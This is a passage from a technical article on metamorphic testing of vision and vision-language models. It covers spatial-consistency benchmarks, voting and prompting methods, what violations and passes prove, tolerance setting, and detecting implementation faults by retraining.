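The other relations also have conditions. Transitivity is exact if "northeast" means anywhere both north and east. If it means a narrow sector around 45°, an object 10 metres east and 1 metre north counts as "east", and a correct answer can break the rule. For three points that do not lie on one line, the triangle relation requires the direct distance to be strictly smaller than the sum of the other two distances. This holds for straight-line distances but not for a robot's step count on a grid, where reaching a point one step forward and one to the right takes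 two steps, which equals the sum.

### MetaSpace scores

The tool generated 30,300 test cases and gave them to six agents, based on GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen-VL, InternVL3.5-8B and DeepSeek-VL2-small. It recorded violations in 90,422 tests, about half of the total. An agent's score for each of eight spatial abilities is the share of tests without a violation, and its overall score is the average of the eight.

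The models' overall scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.52. GPT-5 scored highest, and two much smaller open models, InternVL3.5-8B and DeepSeek-VL2-small, scored 0.47. Five people who answered a tenth of the test cases scored 0.96.

The agents did worst on direction, with every score below 0.38. Most scores for distance, size and depth were above 0.5, and every agent except the one based on Qwen-VL exceeded 0.7 on size. Part of the gap between direction and distance may come from the number of possible answers. An agent guessing at random would satisfy the symmetry relation one time in eight when choosing among eight directions, and one time in three when choosing a distance of one, two or three steps.

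The human scores on the two size relations also need careful interpretation, because Xu and colleagues set the tolerances so that about 90% of human estimates would pass. They then varied the tolerances to see how much the scores changed.

| Relation and participant | Half the tolerance | Chosen tolerance | 1.5 times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-depth, humans | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Size-depth, GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
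| Size-ratio, humans | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Size-ratio, GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o scores about 0.5 below humans on size-depth consistency at every tolerance, so most of its violations are far from borderline. The gap on size ratios is only 0.10 to 0.12.

Xu and colleagues also inspected 1,000 randomly chosen violations by hand and found nine false positives (0.9%), all from the two size relations. The sample also included violations of other relations, so the false-positive rate for the size relations alone must be higher.

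One estimate of how many errors the relations miss comes from running MetaSpace and five existing benchmarks on the same new recordings. Five reviewers judged that 1,080 of the detected errors could affect a robot's work, and MetaSpace found 988 of them (91.5%). The other 92 were consistent mistakes, as when an agent places A to the left of B and B to the right of A, but A is actually to the right of B. The 91.5% doesn't account for errors that all the methods missed.

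### Prompts that help a model compare views

Xu and colleagues examined 100 violations by GPT-4o and found that most errors arose when the model converted a direction from one viewpoint to another. In one example, it described directions correctly within each viewpoint but converted them incorrectly between viewpoints.

They therefore asked GPT-4o to draw a cognitive map before answering. The model placed itself at the centre of an 11-by-11 grid and recorded which square each object occupied. It could then find the direction between a kettle and a window by comparing their squares, without reconstructing the view. On questions about direction that required a change of viewpoint, the map raised the score from 0.11 to 0.45, while asking the model to reason step by step raised it only to 0.15. Even with the map, the model failed more than half of the tests, and the experiment covered only GPT-4o.

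Qiu and colleagues tried two ways to help models match rotated characters: a pair of worked examples, one a true match and one a false match, and a grid showing sample characters at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Both made most models more likely to answer "yes", so the acceptance rate alone exaggerates the benefit. The table shows results for the Malayalam script. It averages the acceptance rate for true matches and the rejection rate for false ones, so a model that gives the same answer to every pair scores 50%.

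| Model | No help | Two examples | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.8% | 88.3% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.1% | 75.5% | 55.3% |

With the grid, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 87% of true matches, up from 2%, but it also accepted 77% of false ones. It had mostly switched from rejecting matches to accepting them. The two examples produced a real improvement for Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5.2, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

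### Combining answers from several versions

A tester can also use an equivariance relation to correct a model's answers. If a picture turns by a further 90°, the angle that the model reports must rise by 90°. Niu and colleagues used this rule for a vote:

1. They turned the input by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.
2. The model estimated the angle of each version.
3. They subtracted the added rotation from each estimate and chose the most frequent result.

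Suppose the true angle is 270° and the model reports 90°, 0°, 90° and 180° for the four versions. We subtract each version's added rotation, add 360° to any negative result, and get estimates of 90°, 270°, 270° and 270°. The majority vote is 270°, which corrects the model's mistake on the original picture.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the 50 pictures rose from 21% to 86% at 270° and was between 80% and 88% at the other angles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached only 52–56% at each angle, and its accuracy on upright pictures fell from 95% to 54%. The method needs four answers per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

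INTCORT applies a similar idea to spatial questions. A small language model first decides whether a question is spatial. If it is, the VLM answers it for the original picture, for both flips and with the question reversed. INTCORT converts the last three answers to match the original picture and question, weights each of the four by the probability that the VLM assigned to the relation word, and picks the answer with the highest total. For example, if the original answer is "left" with a weight of 0.55 and the other three convert to "right" with weights of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, INTCORT picks "right", which totals 1.90.

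Sun and colleagues tested INTCORT on six open models and seven collections of questions. Their headline improvement, averaged over five of the models, is 10.01% relative to the original accuracy, or about 5.7 percentage points. The older Qwen-VL-Chat gained 8.2 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest Qwen model tested, gained 3.6. The method can't correct a mistake that the model repeats in every version.

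### Training on turned pictures

Niu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise rotations, using 1,000 photographs from COCO, and tested it on the 300 pictures in their larger set. Accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from 5% to about 80%. Accuracy at 90° and 270° went up and down throughout training, and each gain at 90° came with a loss at 270°.

They suggest that the image encoder may not distinguish the two quarter turns well enough. Qiu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify most angles from this model's encoder, but that does not rule out the problem, because their classifier received the upright character as well as the turned one. A model that sees only the turned photograph has to infer from its contents which side was originally at the top. Niu and colleagues rewarded only the correct angle during training, so their work does not show whether practice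 with turned pictures would make the model's answers about objects and directions more consistent.

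## When does a violation show a real error, and what does a pass show?

A violation proves the model made at least one error if the relation is valid for that pair of inputs and the tolerance allows for harmless differences. A pass proves much less, because the model can make the same mistake on both inputs or produce output that doesn't depend on the image.

### What one pair of outputs proves

A relation is valid for a pair of inputs if the correct outputs satisfy it. So if a model's outputs violate a valid relation, at least one of those outputs is wrong.

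A violation does not show which output is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and its shifted copy "fox". Either label could be wrong, and if the photograph shows a cat, both are. If the only possible labels are "normal" and "pneumonia", exactly one output is wrong, but the tester still needs a doctor to find out which.

A violation can come from an error in the original output, the follow-up output, or both. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) added imperceptible noise to a street photograph and ran the detector YOLOv4 on both versions. Both outputs contained an error. With the noise, the detector found a car it had missed in the original, but it also labelled a sign as a traffic light, which it had not done before. Noise is not a geometric change, but the same reasoning applies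 to a shift or a rotation.

A pass can mean that both outputs are correct or that both have matching errors. In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) provide evidence of how often a relation can hold while a system fails. Their monitor checks the mirroring relation for steering angles while a small vehicle follows a track marked with coloured tape. On each of two circuits, they recorded 52 drives in which a filter, such as artificial fog or blur, disturbed the camera picture until the vehicle left the track. The mirroring check raised an alarm in 35% of these drives on one circuit and 65% on the other. In the rest, the vehicle left the track without violating the relation by enough to trigger the alarm. They suggest that the monitor had too little time, since the vehicle usually left the track within about five to seven seconds.

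### From violation rate to error rate

For an invariance relation on single labels, the violation rate gives a lower limit on the error rate. Let e₁ be the share of source inputs with a wrong label, e₂ the share of follow-up inputs with a wrong label, and v the violation rate. Every violation contains at least one wrong label, so v cannot exceed the share of pairs that contain one. That share is at most e₁ + e₂. Therefore

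v ≤ e₁ + e₂, and (e₁ + e₂)/2 ≥ v/2.

The average error rate over both versions is at least half the violation rate.

The lower limit can be far below the true error rate. Michaeli and Soudry measured a shift consistency of 83.7% for the ordinary XCiT-Nano model, which means a violation rate of 16.3%. If the shifts left the correct labels unchanged, this implies an average error rate of at least about 8%. The model's accuracy on unshifted pictures was 70.4%, so its error rate according to the labels was 29.6%.

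The same figures give a minimum for the errors the test misses. If 29.6% of the source pictures have a wrong label but only 16.3% of the pairs are violations, at least 13.3% of the pictures get the same wrong label twice, which comparing the two outputs cannot reveal. Even a model that passes on every pair could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Testing more versions of a picture can reveal more errors. Suppose the tester makes k versions that all have the same correct label, and the model's most frequent label occurs m times. At most m of the model's labels can be correct, so at least k − m are wrong. For example, if the model labels six of ten shifted versions of a photograph "dog", three "fox" and one "cat", at least four labels are wrong, and seven are wrong if the animal is a fox.

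Invalid pairs weaken the lower bound on the error rate. If a share v of the pairs violate the relation and the relation is invalid for a share a, all the invalid pairs may be among the violations, so the average error rate is only certain to be at least (v − a)/2. With 10% violations and 2% invalid pairs, this lower bound is 4%.

A similar rule applies to numerical outputs. Suppose a steering model returns 5° for a picture and −1° for its mirror image. The relation requires −5° for the mirror image, so the outputs disagree by 4°. The errors in the two angles must add up to at least 4°, so at least one angle is wrong by 2° or more.

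Testers can also use violations to decide which pictures to label. If 163 of 1,000 pairs are violations, checking those 163 pictures for wrong outputs takes much less work than labelling all 1,000. But this sample leaves out every matching error, so it cannot replace a labelled test. When Duran and colleagues compared violations with labelled tests for pose estimators, each method found failures that the other missed.

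### Causes of false alarms

A false alarm is a violation in which both outputs are acceptable. The main causes need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct output changes | A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 after a half turn | Change the expected label or leave the picture out |
| Mirroring reverses text | A mirrored "b" looks like a "d", so a text reader returns a different word | Leave out pictures with writing |
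| The border cuts off an object | Only half of a bus remains visible after a shift | Cut the expected box at the border, or leave the object out |
| The picture is unrealistic | A car's camera appears to hang upside down | Limit the range to views that the camera could record |
| The output varies between runs | A path predictor returns different paths for the same scene | Repeat the source input and measure the variation |
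| The tolerance is too tight | Two careful people draw boxes that differ by three pixels, but the tester allows one | Widen the tolerance |

Even a perfect detector can have a low IoU with the expected box if the tester doesn't cut that box at the picture's border. Suppose a picture is 640 pixels wide and a bus spans 500 to 620 pixels from the left edge. After a shift of 80 pixels to the right, the simple rule gives an expected box from 580 to 700. A perfect detector returns 580 to 640, so the IoU is only 0.5. If the tester cuts the expected box at 640, the IoU is 1.

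Whether a picture is realistic depends on the system and its task. Ayerdi and colleagues exclude transformations that produce pictures the vehicle would never encounter, because a large deviation on such a picture reveals little about its driving. They use mirroring only for lane keeping, because the relation would be invalid for overtaking, which drivers can usually do on only one side.

The share of violations that are false depends on the model as well as the relation. Suppose a relation is invalid for 1% of test pairs and each of these produces a violation. If a weak model has a violation rate of 30%, one violation in 30 is false. If a better model has a violation rate of 2%, half of its violations are false. Fewer than 1% of the MetaSpace violations that Xu and colleagues checked were false, but their agents broke the relations in about half of all tests. With a more accurate agent,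 a much higher share of violations could be false, so testers need to repeat such checks for each new generation of models.

### Are the transformed pictures too unusual?

A violation may be genuine but occur on a picture unlike anything in the training data. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles*, measured how unusual rotated pictures were for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Their method works as follows:

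1. For each class, a program records how strongly every neuron in the second-to-last layer responds to the training pictures, and how often each level of response occurs.
2. For a new picture, the program looks up how probable each neuron's response is for the class that the network predicts.
3. It adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A high total means that the network responds in an unusual way.

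Merlo and colleagues chose the range of transformations by eye, narrowing it until the pictures kept their meaning. They then rotated training pictures until the network mislabelled them, and analysed only the mislabelled rotations. As a control, they used pictures of random pixels.

| Pictures | Average score, lowest to highest class |
|---|---|
| Training pictures | 437 to 595 |
| Misclassified rotations | 642 to 1,673 |
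| Random pixels | 1,180 to 2,658 |

Results for the rotated pictures varied widely between classes. Rotated pictures that the network mistook for sandals averaged a score of 675, compared with 595 for training pictures of sandals. A randomly chosen picture from the first group outscored one from the second only about 63% of the time. For rotated pictures mistaken for trousers, this figure was over 99%.

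By this measure, the network processed many of the false "sandals" much like ordinary pictures, so those errors are hard to dismiss as reactions to strange input. The false "trousers" produced responses far from those in training, but they may still be real errors, because a tilted dress is still a dress. Whether they matter depends on whether the system will encounter tilted dresses, and that can't be determined from the network's internal responses.

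The study covered one small network. It also left out rotations that the network classified correctly, so it can't show whether failures were more unusual than passes.

A pass can be meaningless. The network labelled about 79% of the random-pixel pictures "shirt". Rotating one of these pictures by 90° produces another picture of random pixels, so the network would probably give many such pairs the same label and pass the test, although no label is correct for either picture.

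### How to set the tolerance

The best starting point for setting the tolerance is the largest error the task can accept. Suppose a robot can grasp an object if the estimated position is within 5 millimetres of the true one. If the tester shifts the scene, the estimates from before and after can both be acceptable and still disagree by 10 millimetres after correcting for the shift, because one may be 5 millimetres too far left and the other 5 millimetres too far right. With a tolerance of 10 millimetres, every violation of a valid relation therefore proves that at least one estimate is too inaccurate for the task.

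If the acceptable error is ε and the transformation preserves distances, the tolerance that avoids false alarms is 2ε. If the tester doubles the size of a picture, an error of ε pixels in the source output becomes 2ε in the expected output, so the tolerance must be 3ε. The same reasoning works for boxes because 1 − IoU behaves like a distance. If the task requires an IoU of at least 0.9 with the true box, two acceptable boxes can have an IoU as low as 0.8 with each other.

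Such a wide tolerance lets some serious errors pass. In the robot example, one estimate could be 9 millimetres off and the other exact. A stricter tolerance catches more of these cases, but then some violations are false alarms and a person has to check them.

If the output varies from run to run, the tester also has to measure that variation. Running the model 20 times on one source input gives 190 pairs of outputs. If 99% of those pairs differ by less than 4 pixels, a tolerance of 4 pixels will cause few false alarms from random variation on that picture. Outputs may vary more on other pictures, so the tester should repeat the measurement on several. If this tolerance exceeds what the task can accept, the model is too variable for the task even without a rotation.

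Ayerdi and colleagues instead derived the tolerance from normal operation, setting it 10% above the largest deviation from the mirroring relation in seven successful laps. To avoid alarms caused by a single odd picture, they combined the deviations from the last ten pictures, giving the most recent ones the most weight. The check raised no false alarms on 30 further normal laps of the same circuit. On a second circuit, which had broken lines and an extra line inside the track, it raised false alarms on about 10% of normal laps, so a tolerance set in one place can be too tight in another.

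This method also makes it easier for an already inconsistent model to pass, because large deviations in normal driving produce a wide tolerance. It can detect that a model has become less reliable than usual, but not whether its usual behaviour is good enough. DeepTest's tolerance had the same weakness, since it grew with the model's error.

Human performance can help determine how large a transformation to use. Hu and colleagues, who tested YOLOv4 with faint noise, propose that a vision model should withstand any change that does not affect human perception. A requirement then has three parts: a precise definition of the transformation, the range of settings that people can handle, and a statement of which outputs must change or stay the same. To find the range, a program tries different settings and estimates what people would notice, using a measure of image quality based on research into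 human vision.

By this measure, noise in one street photograph was invisible up to a variance of 0.067. The noise that caused YOLOv4's errors had a variance of only 0.001. Hu and colleagues did not demonstrate the method on geometric changes. Measures that compare two pictures position by position are poorly suited to such changes, because a shift of a few pixels alters many pixel values even though people hardly notice it. A tester could instead show people rotated pictures and record the angle at which they begin to make mistakes.

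This gives the range of angles, but the tester still has to decide how far the output may deviate at each angle. Human estimates can help set that limit too, as they did for two of MetaSpace's tolerances.

### Stable answers that ignore the picture

The distance between a sofa and a lamp is the same from every camera position, so a model that estimates it should give the same answer for every view. But a model that answers "2 metres" to every question also satisfies this relation. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) tried to separate answers that are stable because the scene has not changed from those that are stable because the model makes little use of the picture.

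They built ViewDiag, a set of 1,308 questions about 176 pairs of objects or regions in 80 scenes. Each pair appears in 2 to 10 views, and the true distance comes from the scene's recorded geometry. The pictures show computer-generated rooms, real rooms and streets. Bhat and Yamasaki looked at three things:

- **Accuracy.** They calculated the average difference between the answer and the true distance.
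- **Variety of answers.** They measured how often a model gave its most common answer. They also calculated the effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the share of each answer. A model that uses four answers equally often scores 4.
- **Internal response.** They took views for which a model gave the same answer and compared the numbers inside the model.

The last column of the table gives the probability that two answers would match exactly if the model picked them at random from its usual answers, regardless of the picture. It is calculated from the effective number of answers.

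| Model | Average error | Share of most common answer | Effective number of answers | Matches by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1.0% | 449.8 | 0.2% |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m | 3.9% | 147.3 | 0.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19.4% | 12.2 | 8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m | 29.7% | 7.5 | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40.1% | 7.2 | 14% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 55.5% | 3.2 | 31% |

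ZoeDepth estimates a depth map, from which a program calculates the distance, and DepthLM is a VLM trained to estimate depth. The other four are general VLMs. LLaVA gave the same answer to more than half of the questions, so its answers would often match across views even if they didn't depend on the images. Its answers varied little and had large errors, which together are good evidence that it relied heavily on a few habitual answers.

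The evidence is weaker for the models in the middle of the table. Their errors are too similar to rank with confidence, and their low variety may partly come from rounding. A VLM that rounds to whole metres has few possible answers even if it bases its estimates on the image, while ZoeDepth's calculation can return almost any value. The variety scores also describe each model's answers over the whole set. They do not measure how often it gave the same answer to two views of the same pair, which a metamorphic test would check.

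Most of the large errors were in street scenes. Qwen2-VL-7B had an average error of 1.03 metres in the real rooms and 16.57 metres on the streets. A tester who looked only at the overall average would therefore learn little about how the model performs indoors.

For Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM, all 512 sampled pairs of views with matching answers had noticeably different internal responses. For SpatialRGPT, a VLM designed for spatial questions, the internal responses were almost identical. Bhat and Yamasaki interpret both patterns as forms of collapse. But a correct model could also respond differently to two views and then reach the same distance, so the pattern in Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM is not evidence of failure by itself. SpatialRGPT's nearly identical responses are more suspicious because the views differed.

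An equivariance relation checks more directly whether a model uses the picture. If the camera moves 2 metres straight towards a lamp, the estimated distance to the lamp must fall by 2 metres. A model that always answers "2 metres" passes the sofa-and-lamp test but fails this one. The tester only has to know how far the camera moved. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer VLMs need their own tests.

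### Code faults and learned weaknesses

A violation may come from a mistake in the program, such as code that confuses an image's width with its height. It may also come from a weakness that a correctly programmed network learned, for instance because its training images rarely showed a tilted horizon. The two outputs do not show which of these caused the violation. More training data could fix the learned weakness but would not fix the code.

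*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) looked for code faults by transforming the training pictures as well as the test pictures. One of its relations requires a network trained and tested on rotated pictures to perform almost as well as one trained and tested on upright pictures. Rotating every filter in a convolutional network along with the pictures produces the same result in rotated form, so an equally good network exists for the rotated pictures. Experiments suggested that training usually finds one of similar quality.

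Retraining also removes some causes of false alarms. Rotating every training picture by 180° makes a handwritten 6 look like a 9 and a 9 look like a 6, but each keeps its original label. The network can learn these swapped shapes as easily as the original ones.

Dwarakanath and colleagues planted small faults in the code of ResNet-32, a classifier for ten kinds of object. They trained each faulty program separately on the original pictures and on seven variants, three rotated by multiples of 90° and four with rows and columns exchanged. They compared the loss on the test pictures throughout training and recorded a violation if its standard deviation across the eight sets of pictures exceeded 9 at any point. With the correct code, the standard deviation was 3.6.

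This geometric relation caught 6 of the 16 faults. The other three relations, which reordered the colour channels or changed the pixel values, missed three of those six, including a reversed sign that made training reward large weights instead of penalising them. All four relations together caught eight faults. They missed every fault that changed the network's architecture, because the altered network still learned equally well from all versions of the data.

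The limit of 9 affects this result. Two of the faults that only the geometric relation caught had values of 9.1, so a slightly higher limit would have missed them. A limit of 5 would have caught the same number of faults as 9.

The paper's headline detection rate of 71% also includes results for an older type of classifier, for which the relations caught all 12 faults. These were six faults, each in two configurations, and all six made the program read the labels from the wrong column. None of the relations for that classifier was geometric.

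Dwarakanath and colleagues fixed the random numbers used in training so that differences between runs would not look like faults. This worked on CPUs but not on GPUs. In *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, ur Rehman and Izurieta (2025) therefore let the results vary and compared many runs statistically. They tested two classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each relation, they trained a classifier 30 times on the original images and 30 times on transformed ones, then compared the predictions for each test image.

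Three of their seven relations are geometric. Two are reflections, which they call flipping and mirroring, and the third is a rotation by 180°. The others blur or sharpen the X-ray, scatter dots over it or add a small rectangle near the border. The table combines the results of their four statistical methods.

| Relation | Planted faults caught, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Flipping | 12 |
| Mirroring | 12 |
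| Rotation by 180° | 11 |
| All seven relations | 12 |

The number of faults caught depended heavily on the statistical method. For the first classifier, rotation caught none of the seven faults when ur Rehman and Izurieta compared only the most frequent label, but five when they compared the average probabilities that the classifiers assigned to a label. A fault can make a classifier less certain without changing its answer, so comparing labels alone can miss it.

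More sensitive comparisons can also cause more false alarms. At the study's 5% significance level, comparing all 624 test pictures separately would produce about 31 significant differences by chance for a correct program. Ur Rehman and Izurieta checked that the transformations did not greatly affect the accuracy of the fault-free classifiers. A stronger control would be to run the same picture-by-picture comparison on the fault-free code and count the violations.

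In each classifier, one fault escaped all seven relations. It made every trained network return the same label and probabilities for all test pictures, so the predictions satisfied every invariance relation even though they were useless. Checking that the classifier's outputs differ for at least some pictures would have exposed the fault.

Tests that require retraining take a lot of computation. The ResNet experiments took 163 days of computing time, even though Dwarakanath and colleagues used only a tenth of the available pictures. For a large model, a developer could run these tests on a small version that uses the same training code.

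Ayerdi and colleagues show that a relation can sometimes detect faulty training without retraining the network. They trained steering networks with an unsuitable learning rate, noisy pictures or wrong steering angles, and recorded 60 drives that ended off the track. The mirroring check raised an alarm in all 60, while checks based on brightness, contrast, noise and blur did so in 77% to 83%. These drives lasted longer than those with disturbed pictures, which gave the checks more time to raise an alarm. With a different network in a driving simulator, mirroring detected only 43% of the incidents caused by faulty training, while the contrast check detected 88%.
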